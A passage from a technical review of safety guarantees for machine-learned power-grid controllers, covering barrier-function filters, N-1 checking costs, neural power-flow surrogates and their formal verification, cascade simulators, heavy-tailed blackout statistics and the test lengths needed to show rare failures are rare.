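which means that the margin may shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per step. Suppose $h = 1 - \max_\ell \rho_\ell$ and $\alpha = 0.25$. A grid at ρ = 0.80 may rise to 0.85 at the next step and to about 0.89 at the one after, but it can never pass 1.

With $\alpha = 1$, the condition becomes the one-step check with a threshold of 1. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the controller more cautious, but the guarantee comes from proving that every state in the set has an available action that meets the condition. Malik also tested a "barrier-style" filter, which gave a peak of 0.83 with no vetoes, but did not prove that such an action always exists.

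Proofs are easier for quantities that a controller can adjust gradually. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) applies barrier functions to frequency and voltage. Its filter makes the smallest change to an existing controller's command that satisfies the barrier condition, and a separate calculation bounds every state the grid could reach over a few seconds. The guarantee holds only if the grid starts within its limits and the generators can respond strongly enough. On a 39-node test grid, two generator nodes began with voltages outside the permitted range, so the researchers had to leave them out.

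Speed and communication also restrict what a controller can do. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) presents a filter for inverters, the electronics that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. The ideal version keeps the frequency within its limits but needs a central computer and a full model. The practical version uses only local measurements, and the paper proves a bound on how far the frequency might then exceed its limits. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives a similar result for disturbances, under which the controller can only keep the state within a somewhat enlarged set. The designer therefore has to set the boundary some distance inside the true limit.

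The same approach could limit line loading when the controller adjusts generators. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) proposes a barrier filter for the automatic system that corrects generator output over seconds to minutes. In a simplified model with fixed topology, each line's flow changes in proportion to those corrections, so the filter could trim a command just enough to keep the flow within the line's limit. The proposal is for future research and has no test results yet.

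Switching is harder because a breaker is either open or closed, so the filter cannot adjust the action by a few per cent. Albustami and colleagues' theory applies only between switching events. *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (Kamali, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) addresses switching with a controller that chooses among a fixed number of modes, each with its own equations of motion. A search program looks for a barrier function under which every state in the set has at least one safe mode.

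Their largest example has six state variables and six modes, and took about 15 minutes to solve. The computation needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, and even the 14-substation grid has 20 lines and 178 busbar arrangements. Their model also has no random disturbances and lets the controller change mode at any moment, while a grid controller must handle outages and may have to wait 15 minutes before switching the same substation again. None of these works finds a control-invariant set for switching on a transmission grid.

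### What a one-step check misses

Most proposed shields for grids therefore rely on simulation, but simulating a single step leaves out much, including later demand. A shield may approve an action that leaves a line at ρ = 0.96 because the next step looks safe. If the flow then grows by 2% per step, the line passes its limit 15 minutes later. By then, other switching may have made the action hard to reverse. Malik acknowledges this weakness and suggests simulating several steps ahead. As the corridor example shows, that would still miss the effect of the next contingency unless the simulation also removes lines.

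Errors in the model affect every prediction, however far ahead the shield looks. If the true loading can be up to 5% higher than predicted, the threshold has to be about 0.95 to keep the line within its limit. For an error of 15%, it has to be 0.87. Malik's threshold of 0.98 allows for an error of about 2%. A lower threshold causes more vetoes, which makes a good fallback more important. Such a margin doesn't help if the model shows a tripped line as still in service, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

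### The cost of checking every outage

The N-1 rule can partly supply the missing fallback. If the shield approves only topologies in which every line would stay within its limit after any single outage, doing nothing is safe for line flows immediately after the next outage. The controller must still restore N-1 security before another element fails.

The table gives the estimated computation for the 118-substation grid, which has 187 cases, one for each of its 186 lines and one for the intact grid. The estimates are based on an assumed 10 milliseconds per power-flow calculation on one processor.

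| Check | Calculations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One action, intact grid, one step | 1 | 10 ms |
| One action, every line outage, one step | 187 | 1.9 seconds |
| One action, every line outage, 12 steps (an hour) | 2,244 | 22 seconds |
| 50 actions, every line outage, 12 steps | 112,200 | 19 minutes |
| One action, 50 possible responses to each outage, N-1 check of each response | 1.7 million | 4.9 hours |

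A shield could easily check one action against every outage for the next hour within a five-minute step. The check in the last row is closer to a proof of recoverability, because it tests whether the controller could make the grid N-1 secure again after each outage. Its calculations are independent, so 1,000 processors could finish them in about 18 seconds. The search can also stop as soon as it finds a response that works.

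A real grid is much larger. With 2,000 outages to consider, the same recovery check takes about 200 million calculations. That would take more than half an hour on 1,000 processors, and longer still because each calculation is slower on a larger grid. Checking ten possible paths for wind and demand instead of one would multiply the work by ten. Allowing for a second outage after the controller's response would multiply it by about 100,000, since the program would have to test 50 further responses to each of 2,000 outages.

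Engineers can reduce the work by screening cases with the DC approximation, as the Elia Group program does, but they would have to pick out the outages that threaten the voltage and add them to the AC list themselves.

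## Learned substitutes for grid calculations and proofs about their errors

A shield that checks every outage spends nearly all its time solving power-flow equations. At 10 milliseconds per calculation, one processor needs about five and a half hours to test 1,000 topologies against 2,000 outages each, but control-room operators have only minutes. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to estimate the results much faster. The estimates are usually close, but one inaccurate estimate can hide an overload.

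### What the models estimate

Some models replace the power-flow calculation. They take the production and consumption at each node and predict the voltages, which determine the line flows. Screening models predict which contingencies would break a limit, so exact software has to check only those. Optimisation proxies replace optimal power flow, the search for the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand and keep every line, voltage and generator within its limits.

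*GENCO* (2026) describes a model that predicts AC flows up to 30 times faster than Newton–Raphson, the standard iterative method. That would cut the five and a half hours to about 11 minutes. The model takes twice as long as a DC calculation and its errors in the balance of real power are about as large, but unlike the DC calculation, it also predicts voltage and reactive power. There is little need for learning to compute DC flows alone, because *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025) showed that a conventional solver on graphics cards already computes billions of them per second.

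*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs on grids of 57 to 793 nodes. The "power" design predicts generator settings, then uses a conventional power-flow calculation to find the rest, and was 40 to 140 times as fast as a full optimisation. The "voltage" design predicts the voltage at every node, so it needs no further solver, and was 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast. Both came within about 4% of the lowest cost.

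The voltage design does not guarantee exact power balance. On the 793-node grid, total production and consumption differed by only 0.8% because surpluses at some nodes cancelled shortages at others, but the average mismatch at an individual load was 10.5%. Small voltage errors also cause large flow errors on connections with very low reactance. In an example from Giraud and colleagues, a 1% voltage error changes the flow on such a connection by about 5,000 MW.

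In *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) tested GridSFM, a pretrained model from Microsoft. It took 1.32 seconds on a synthetic Texas grid and 0.157 seconds on a synthetic South Carolina grid. Without extra training on the Texas grid, its typical prediction for that grid had a node where power in and power out differed by 648 MW, about the output of a mid-sized power station. Every prediction for the South Carolina grid broke a thermal limit, even after extra training.

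The predicted costs were still close to optimal, so cost was a poor guide to whether the grid could run as predicted. A conventional solver had to correct every prediction. Starting the solver from the model's prediction saved a modest amount of time when the model had extra training, but without that training it slowed the solver on one of the two grids.

### Why average error misleads

A model can have a low average error and still miss an overload. Suppose it predicts the highest ρ after each of 2,000 outages. In 1,999 cases it is off by 0.01, and in the last, the only overload, it predicts 0.95 when the true value is 1.20. Its average error is 0.0101. Accuracy can mislead in the same way. If four of the 2,000 outages are dangerous, a program that labels every outage safe is 99.8% accurate but misses all four.

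In security screening, a false negative is a dangerous case that the model labels safe. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that the model misses:

$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{missed}}{\text{missed} + \text{caught}}$$

False alarms cost computing time or unnecessary redispatch. A false negative leaves the grid exposed without anyone knowing.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, trained a neural network to judge whether a 9-node grid was N-1 secure, using DC flows. It classified 98.3% of 1,500 test cases correctly and missed 11 of the 1,174 insecure ones, a false negative rate of 0.9%. Those 11 made up 3.4% of the 322 cases it judged secure, and this rate would matter more to a grid operator because it shows how far to trust a "secure" verdict. The errors lay close to the boundary between secure and insecure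 states, where a congested grid often operates.

Designers can reduce false negatives by accepting more false alarms. *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses a graph neural network to estimate the probability that each contingency will affect the dispatch, and keeps the contingencies whose probability exceeds a threshold. It then predicts which limits each remaining contingency would reach. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude an outage with a predicted probability of 0.3, while a threshold of 0.1 would keep it, along with many harmless outages.

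If exact software checks the final dispatch against the full list of contingencies, it will find a missed outage, and the grid operator will lose only the time it takes to solve the problem again. Without that check, the grid will run on a dispatch that isn't secure against that outage.

Combinations of outages are harder to check in full, since 2,000 elements form about 2 million pairs. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) uses calculations on the intact grid and on single outages to rank combinations, then checks those ranked most dangerous with AC calculations. This ranking could underrate outages that do far more harm together than separately, as with the three parallel lines described earlier.

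The choice of test data can also hide failures. *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025) used 12,000 cases per grid, of which only 5% had a changed topology, and discarded every case in which the conventional solver failed or gave unrealistic voltages. Some of the discarded cases may have been close to voltage collapse, where a warning would be most useful. The *PFΔ* (2025) benchmark varies load, generation and topology together. It also generates cases without the usual limits on voltage and line flow, so models have to handle overloaded grids too.

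### How to prove a worst case

Testing cannot cover every input, because demand varies continuously. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis were the first to apply formal verification to neural networks for power systems, using an encoding from earlier machine-learning research. The encoding works for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum $x$ of its inputs and outputs $z = \max(0, x)$.

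For each unit, the verification program finds bounds $L$ and $U$ between which $x$ must lie. It then adds a binary variable $r$, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Four linear conditions reproduce the unit exactly:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z \le U r, \qquad z \le x - L(1-r)$$

If $r = 0$, the first and third conditions force $z$ to be 0. If $r = 1$, the second and fourth force $z$ to equal $x$. The whole neural network becomes a list of linear conditions with some binary variables, which a mixed-integer optimiser can handle. The optimiser then searches all permitted inputs for the one that breaks a limit by the largest amount.

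For example, suppose a city draws between 300 and 500 MW. A cheap remote plant supplies it over a line with a limit of 400 MW, and a dearer local plant covers the rest. A neural network with two ReLUs sets the remote plant's output $g$ from the demand $d$:

$$z_1 = \max(0,\ d-420), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\ d-460), \qquad g = d - 1.5 z_1 + 0.5 z_2$$

Of five tests, at demands of 300, 350, 400, 450 and 500 MW, only one shows an overload. It is 5 MW, so the average overload across the tests is 1 MW. The optimiser instead maximises $g - 400$ over the whole range of demand.

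| $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Demand | Output $g$ | Largest overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 to 420 MW | $d$ | 20 MW |
| 1 | 0 | 420 to 460 MW | $630 - 0.5d$ | 20 MW |
| 1 | 1 | 460 to 500 MW | 400 MW | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Impossible | | |

The worst case is an overload of 20 MW at a demand of 420 MW, four times the worst that the tests found.

Two units have only four combinations, but the 150 units in Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's neural network have about 10⁴⁵. Optimisers use branch and bound to avoid trying them all. They first let each $r$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but overstates the violation. In the example, this gives a ceiling of 32 MW on the violation. The optimiser then sets $r_2$ to 0 and to 1 in turn and gets ceilings of 20 MW and 0. Since a demand of 420 MW causes a 20 MW overload, which equals the higher ceiling, the search ends without splitting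 on $r_1$. If time runs out before the search finishes, the ceiling is still valid but may be far too high.

If a model labels grid states safe or unsafe, the optimiser can search for the smallest input change that flips the label. Any smaller change provably leaves the label the same, though the label may be wrong for all of these inputs. The search took about 5.5 seconds per case on the 9-node grid. With 80% of the neural network's connections removed, it took 0.3 seconds, but missed insecure cases rose from 11 to 15.

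### How far verification has scaled

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) extended the method to models that choose generator outputs using the DC approximation. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table shows how far the resulting flows exceeded line limits, averaged over five neural networks per grid.

| Grid | Average in tests | Worst in 100,000 samples | Proven worst case |
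|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 nodes | 1.4 MW | 16 MW | 511 MW |
| 162 nodes | 2.1 MW | 180 MW | 974 MW |
| 300 nodes | 96 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

On the 118-node grid, the true worst case was nearly 33 times the worst in the samples. For the 57-node grid, there is a proof that no permitted demand can make the model overload a line. Worst cases usually lay at the edges of the permitted range, so designers can reduce them by training a model on a wider range than they intend to use. On three of the grids, cutting eight percentage points from each end of the range reduced every worst case by more than 80%.

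*Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) aims to make exact verification practical for larger grids. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) tested DC models on grids of up to 1,354 nodes, limiting each search to six hours. It measured how much extra the model's choices could cost, but not whether they were safe.

Specialised verifiers have made the search faster. The best known, α,β-CROWN, computes linear upper and lower bounds on the neural network's output over a range of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into smaller parts and bounds each one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that a graphics card can process tens of thousands of these parts at once. In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for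 Power Systems*, Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) adapted the verifier to DC optimal power flow, where it can be more than 100 times faster than a leading commercial optimiser. They also combined the checks of many limits into one search.

AC equations are much harder to verify because they multiply voltages together. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) explains that this adds quadratic constraints to a problem that already has many binary variables. Giraud and colleagues verified AC models of up to 793 nodes by settling for upper bounds on the worst cases instead of exact values. They also trained some models with a penalty on the upper bound. The table shows how far the voltage design broke its limits on the 793-node grid, with voltages as a share of nominal.

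| | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Generator output, worst in 5,000 tests | 75 MW | 76 MW |
| Generator output, proven ceiling | 382,000 MW | 466 MW |
| Voltage, worst in 5,000 tests | 1% | 5% |
| Voltage, proven ceiling | 5,300% | 35% |

The ceiling of 382,000 MW is nearly 30 times the grid's entire demand. It results from loose bounds and a five-minute time limit, and no real prediction is likely to come close to it. Training with the penalty made the ceilings far more informative, but a possible voltage error of 35% is still much too large for a grid whose voltages must stay within about 10% of nominal. The penalty also raised the average mismatch at individual loads from 10.5% to 15.1%. On the 57-node grid, training with the penalty let the researchers prove that no line could overload.

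The power design keeps supply and demand in balance, but this method cannot verify its line flows because a separate iterative solver computes them. Tests of that design found overloaded lines on all three larger grids. A designer therefore has to choose between a model whose flows obey the equations and one whose flows a verifier can bound.

In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to decide which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk, a task closer to that of the switching agents described earlier. Solving this problem exactly takes more than 15 hours on a 118-node grid. The researchers then searched for the demand and fire-risk inputs for which the neural network's choices would cut off the most customers, even after operators had redispatched generation as well as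 possible.

The search took about 30 seconds for the largest neural network, which had nearly 10 million parameters. In all 12 combinations of grid and neural network, it found 1.15 to 3.6 times as much load shedding as the worst of 100 random samples. The search cannot prove that a neural network is safe. Worse cases may exist, because it looks for a local worst case and simplifies the AC equations in a way that tends to understate the damage.

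### Repairing the output

Instead of proving that a model never breaks a limit, designers can correct its output each time. Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, argues that proxies with repair or completion layers are trustworthy by design because they return feasible solutions. A completion layer lets the neural network choose some quantities and calculates the others from the grid equations. A repair layer can move the proposed outputs $\hat p$ to the nearest point in the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, which contains every combination that meets the limits:

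$$p^* = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{F}} \lVert p - \hat p \rVert^2$$

Suppose two plants must supply exactly 500 MW in total, and the line from the first can carry at most 280 MW. The neural network outputs 300 MW for the first plant and 230 MW for the second. The projection changes these to 280 and 220 MW, which meets both conditions. Reducing only the first plant's output to 280 MW would leave the total at 510 MW, 10 MW too high.

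A repair layer fails if the feasible set is empty. After a severe outage or a bad switching decision, there may be no combination of generator outputs that keeps every line within its limit, so operators have to shed load or change the topology. In the wildfire study, the neural networks sometimes switched off so many lines on the 118-node grid that the redispatch problem had no solution. The researchers attributed this to how they had formulated the problem and replaced those samples with new ones.

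The layer also enforces only the constraints that its designer included. A projection based on DC flows can return a dispatch that breaks a voltage limit, and one based on the intact grid can return a dispatch that fails N-1. Projecting with the full AC equations is itself a hard optimisation problem, and solving it may take up most of the time that the neural network saved. Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can easily keep generator settings within limits but cannot directly set voltages and line flows across the grid.

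Finally, the correction may be too large to carry out in time. A correction of 200 MW is of little use in an emergency if the plant can change its output by only 5 MW a minute. Tekeler (2026), in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, calculated the largest correction a projection might need to make. The search found the exact answer for grids of 3 and 14 nodes, but at 37 nodes the best result left a gap of 55% between the worst case found and the proven upper limit.

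### What a proof covers

A proof applies to one neural network with fixed parameters, so a retrained network needs a new proof. It also covers only a stated range of inputs. Venzke and colleagues' guarantees, for example, hold only for demand between 60% and 100% of its maximum. A grid operator could have software reject inputs outside the range, but would then need another controller for the hours when this happens, which may well be the most difficult ones.

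The equations must also match the grid. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed topology, so their proofs would no longer hold once an agent split a substation. In 2023, Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis described how to include single line outages, using a binary variable for each line. Covering the 66,810 busbar arrangements of the 36-substation grid would require many separate proofs or many more variables, and each added variable can lengthen the search.

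For dynamic stability, a proof may not be feasible at all. *Closing the Loop* (2022) describes a model trained to predict how well a planned North Sea wind-power hub would damp oscillations, but the simulation of the hub was too complex to use in a worst-case proof.

Even a complete proof relies on the data the control room supplies. If a line's recorded rating is too high, or the state estimator still shows a tripped line as in service, the proof applies to a different grid from the real one, even though the inputs may lie well within the verified range.

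## Why simulated tests cannot easily rule out rare cascades

The proofs in the previous section cover single calculations. Finding out how a controller behaves over months and years requires running it, which has to be done in simulation until a grid operator trusts it on a live network. Simulated tests measure ordinary overloads fairly well because these happen often, but a test may not produce any large cascades. When a large cascade does occur, how it unfolds depends heavily on the simulator.

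### How programs simulate a cascade

Most cascade simulators first remove the lines that fail initially and recalculate the flows. They then open any lines above their limits and recalculate, repeating this step until no line is overloaded. If the grid splits, they cut generation or demand in each part until the two match. The size of the blackout is the demand left without supply at the end.

Programs differ in which lines they open in each round. Suppose an outage leaves one line at ρ = 1.40 and another at 1.05. Some programs open both at once. Others open only the first, which is more overloaded, and then check whether the second is still overloaded, as in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020).

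The best-known program of this kind is OPA, named after the institutions in Oak Ridge, Wisconsin and Alaska that developed it. It uses DC flows and adds a slower loop that covers years of grid development, in which demand grows and the lines that overloaded or failed in a blackout get slightly higher limits afterwards. *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020) applies OPA to the Balearic Islands and simulates 100,000 days. *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures* (2014) lists several successors to OPA, including a version with AC flows, and other models, such as one for hidden relay failures.

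Dynamic simulators calculate the state of the grid in steps of a fraction of a second, including how each generator speeds up or slows down and when each relay acts after its own delay. They can therefore show generators losing synchronism, but they are slow. In *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Dai, Preece and Panteli, 2022), simulating 1,000 double outages on a 200-node grid took 14.8 hours on a desktop computer. Tripling the time step from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds cut the run by about two hours, but lowered the estimated average loss by 16% because the program missed some automatic load shedding. A 2,000-node grid has more than 2 million possible double outages. Simulating them all would take over three years even if each case ran as fast as on the 200-node grid, and cases on a larger grid take longer.

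Elia Group has added an optional cascade module, described in *Cascade Simulation*, to its topology optimisation software, ToOp. The module starts from the flows calculated after a contingency. It checks whether each line's loading exceeds a threshold and whether the impedance each distance relay would measure falls within that relay's zones. If either check finds a trip, the module disconnects the affected equipment, applies any special protection schemes (also called remedial action schemes), recalculates the flows and repeats the checks. It stops when nothing more trips, when the flow equations have no solution, or after a chosen number of rounds (five in the documentation's example).

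Most of the simpler models don't represent individual relays, so including them is a real improvement. However, the grid operator must enter the relay settings, or the module checks only for overloads. The module also uses a single overload threshold for the whole grid, so it could not represent the German line whose two ends had different trip settings in 2006. The relay table has no column for time delays, so the module shows the order of trips in rounds but not whether staff would have had ten seconds or ten minutes to respond.

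### How far the simulators agree

Researchers compare two simulators by giving them the same initial outages and checking which lines fail afterwards. The path agreement is the number of lines that fail in both simulations divided by the number that fail in at least one. If lines 1 to 4 fail in one simulation and lines 3 to 6 fail in the other, the path agreement is 2/6, or about 0.33.

*Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) compares the dynamic simulator COSMIC with a DC program on a 2,383-node grid. Cotilla-Sanchez repeated the comparison in *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2024) on a small standard grid with 120 lines, after adjusting the overload relays in the two programs to match.

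| Grid and initial outages | Path agreement |
|---|---|
| 2,383 nodes, 336 dangerous pairs of lines | 0.19 |
| The same, first ten outages only | 0.35 |
| 120 lines, pairs | 0.56 |
| 120 lines, triples | 0.17 |

The programs' results match best early in a cascade and after milder initial outages. They also match better on which lines are dangerous than on how a cascade unfolds. In Cotilla-Sanchez's test, all ten lines that most often started cascades in the DC program were also on the dynamic simulator's list, and the two programs had four of the five lines that most often failed later in common. A grid operator could therefore use either program to decide which lines to strengthen, but should be wary of using one to predict the course of a particular blackout.

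The two programs in the 2014 comparison differed even more on blackout size. For the same 1,200 random double outages, the largest loss was 2,639 MW in the DC program and 24,602 MW in COSMIC. Much of this gap arises because COSMIC counts any part of the grid whose equations it cannot solve as completely blacked out. In one set of runs, the 2.5% of runs with the largest losses contributed about 615 MW of the 644 MW average loss. A failed calculation can indicate a real voltage collapse or merely a numerical problem, so the estimated risk depends largely on how the program treats such cases.

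*Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies* (Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2018) compares several widely used programs that all leave out generator dynamics. Their results, too, showed common trends but also discrepancies, and Ciapessoni and colleagues warn that the choice of tool can change an engineer's recommendations.

Recorded outages provide a more independent check. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) reports that OPA reproduced the recorded distribution of blackout sizes and the rate at which outages led to more outages, using a 1,553-node model of the western North American grid. The researchers had first added weather effects and set one weather parameter close to its value in the same records. On a similar model, *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network*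 (2015) found that successive failures averaged 4.5 steps apart in OPA and 3.8 in the records.

These matches show that OPA gets the overall statistics about right for the grid as people have operated it. But they provide little evidence about how the grid would respond to a controller that moves busbars every few minutes, because no such controller was in use when the utilities recorded the outages.

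### Assumed line limits

Many academic studies have no data on real line limits. Researchers often assume instead that each line's limit is its initial flow multiplied by a fixed number, called the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1.05, every line starts at ρ = 0.95.

Bourne, O'Sullivan and Arcaute (2019), in *Don't go chasing artificial waterfalls*, tested this assumption on the British high-voltage grid, using the actual limits of 698 lines. The average tolerance was about 5, which corresponds to a loading of around 0.2, whereas most studies assume a tolerance below 2. They then removed substations in random order until the grid collapsed, and compared the order in which the other substations lost supply with the order under the real limits. The correlation was only 0.28 with a tolerance of 1.05, compared with 0.85 when the lines had no limits and so could not overload.

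A low tolerance can therefore make cascades seem much more common than they are. However, Bourne and colleagues used a single pattern of demand, and lines run closer to their limits in the hours that worry operators. Basing each line's limit on its initial flow is especially unsuitable for testing topology actions. A line that carries little power at the start gets a very low limit, so switching power onto it looks dangerous even if the real line has plenty of spare capacity.

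### Heavy-tailed blackout sizes

Large blackouts are rare, but far more common than a bell curve or an exponential distribution would suggest. Above a certain size, the probability that a blackout exceeds $x$ roughly follows a power law:

$$P(S > x) \approx C x^{-\alpha}$$

A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. If $\alpha = 1$, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. The North American exponents in the table come from *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016), which is based on 22 years of reports. The figures for other countries come from earlier studies cited in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023), with 1 subtracted to convert them to the same form. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address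 the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) covers local distribution networks, where most outages have causes other than cascades.

| Blackouts | Measure of size | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Western North America | Power lost | 0.98 |
| Eastern North America | Power lost | 0.82 |
| North America as a whole | Power lost | 1.16 |
| Norway | Power lost | 0.7 |
| China | Energy not supplied | 0.8 |
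| New Zealand | Energy not supplied | 0.6 |
| Five US distribution utilities | Cost to customers | 0.73 to 1.47 |

In 22 years of data, the western grid had about five blackouts a year of more than 100 MW. They averaged roughly 1,500 MW, but one reached 30,000 MW. If blackout sizes followed an exponential distribution with that average, one that large would occur about once in 100 million years.

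The exact form of the tail is less certain. The power law fits the eastern data poorly, and *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) concludes that it does not describe the full range of the European data. Researchers also disagree about the cause. The developers of OPA suggest that rising demand and repairs after blackouts keep the grid near a critical point. Nesti and colleagues argue that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do. They also argue that the average blackout size is finite, which requires an exponent above 1.

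This dispute matters less for testing than it might seem. A pure power law with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average. With an exponent between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the standard deviation is infinite, so estimates of the average converge very slowly. Real blackouts cannot exceed the size of the grid, but their average size is still hard to estimate. Carreras and colleagues calculate that the average over one year falls within 500 MW of the true average only 15% of the time, and the average over ten years only slightly more than half the time.

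This could mislead someone testing a controller. Suppose the exponent is 1, blackouts range from 100 to 100,000 MW, and a new controller halves the number of small blackouts but doubles the number of very large ones.

| Size | Blackouts before | Total loss before | Blackouts after | Total loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 MW | 901 | 230,000 MW | 450 | 115,000 MW |
| 1,000 to 10,000 MW | 90 | 230,000 MW | 90 | 230,000 MW |
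| 10,000 to 100,000 MW | 9 | 230,000 MW | 18 | 460,000 MW |
| Total | 1,000 | 690,000 MW | 558 | 805,000 MW |

The controller prevents 44% of blackouts but increases the total loss by 17%. At five blackouts a year, the "before" columns cover 200 years. A five-year trial of the controller would probably include about 14 blackouts instead of 25 and would have a 64% chance of including none of the very large ones, so the controller would look successful.

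Large blackouts may do more harm than the table shows, because they also last longer. Carreras and colleagues estimate that, if cost is proportional to the megawatts lost, western blackouts above 1,000 MW carry nearly three times the total risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost grows with the megawatts lost raised to the power 1.5, their preferred assumption, the ratio is about 12.

Ahmad and Dobson suggest reporting how often large events occur and the average of the logarithm of their cost, both of which can be estimated from far less data. Competition scores for grid agents measure neither, since an episode usually ends as soon as any customer loses supply.

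### How long a test has to be

If failures occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the probability of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, a tester needs enough failure-free years to bring this probability down to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

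| Claim to be shown | Failure-free years | Simulated weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one failure in a year | 3 | 156 |
| Less than one in 10 years | 30 | 1,560 |
| Less than one in 100 years | 300 | 15,600 |

If one failure occurs during the test, the test must cover about 47 years instead of 30 to support the claim that the controller fails at most once in 10 years on average. A good controller can also fail the test by bad luck, since one that fails once in 100 years on average has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

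The 2020 competition tested agents on 24 weeks. Completing them all without a failure would show only that an agent fails less often than about once every eight weeks. Blackouts above 10,000 MW occur on the western North American grid about once every 11 years. Showing that a controller does not make them more frequent would take 33 years without such a blackout.

A fast simulator can produce this many weeks, but making them valid evidence about the real grid is much harder. Thirty years of five-minute steps require about 3.2 million power-flow calculations, which take about nine hours on one processor at 10 milliseconds each. Even 300 years would take less than four days, not counting the agent's own trial simulations.

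The simulated weeks have to resemble real ones, including the rare weeks that lead to failures. If a synthetic weather generator never produces a calm, hot week across a whole region, even 15,600 simulated weeks will not test the controller in those conditions. Replaying one year 30 times with small changes is much weaker evidence than simulating 30 different years. The simulator also has to include whatever could cause a blackout. Suppose a controller would cause a blackout once in 20 years on average, and a fifth of these blackouts would come from relay errors and voltage problems that the simulator omits. No number of simulated weeks would reveal those blackouts, which would occur about once in 100 years.

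The controller also has to stay the same. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any situation, including those it handled well, so the record should start again from zero. Rebuilding it in simulation takes a few days of computing. In real operation, an agent retrained every year would never build up a 30-year record. Thirty control rooms running identical copies could gather 30 years of experience in one year, but their grids differ, and one heatwave could affect many of them at once.

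Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined this problem in software, where some safety requirements were too strict to confirm by testing. They note that the most frequently quoted was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours for civil aircraft. Showing this by testing alone would take about 340,000 years of testing without a failure. They also considered other evidence, such as the record of past repairs, models of the program's structure and good engineering practice. Combining these sources supports a somewhat stronger claim, but one still far short of the requirement.

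A target of one blackout in 100 years is over a thousand times less strict than the aircraft requirement, so it is easier to test whether a grid controller meets it. But engineers could also read the code of the aircraft programs, and they can't check a machine-learned controller that way.

Acting only when two controllers agree doesn't remove the need for extensive testing. If each makes a dangerous choice in one situation out of 1,000, both will be wrong in one out of a million only if their errors are independent. The same unusual situation may mislead both, especially if they trained on the same simulator. Confirming that rate by testing would take about 3 million situations without a joint error.

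Bishop argues that engineers can make stronger safety claims if they count protection outside the software and the correction of faults after they appear. Suppose staff and other safeguards prevent nine out of ten of a controller's dangerous errors from causing a blackout. The controller could then make a dangerous error once in 10 years and still cause a blackout only once in 100 years, so 30 years of failure-free testing would be enough instead of 300.

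This is a good argument for keeping people and separate safeguards in place, but they help only if they work when the controller fails. A wrong line rating or an outdated grid model that misleads the controller will probably mislead the control-room operators too. Faults are also harder to correct in a learned policy, because retraining to remove one error may introduce another, whereas a programmer can fix one faulty rule without changing the others.

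### Finding rare failures faster

Several methods avoid waiting for rare events to happen by chance.

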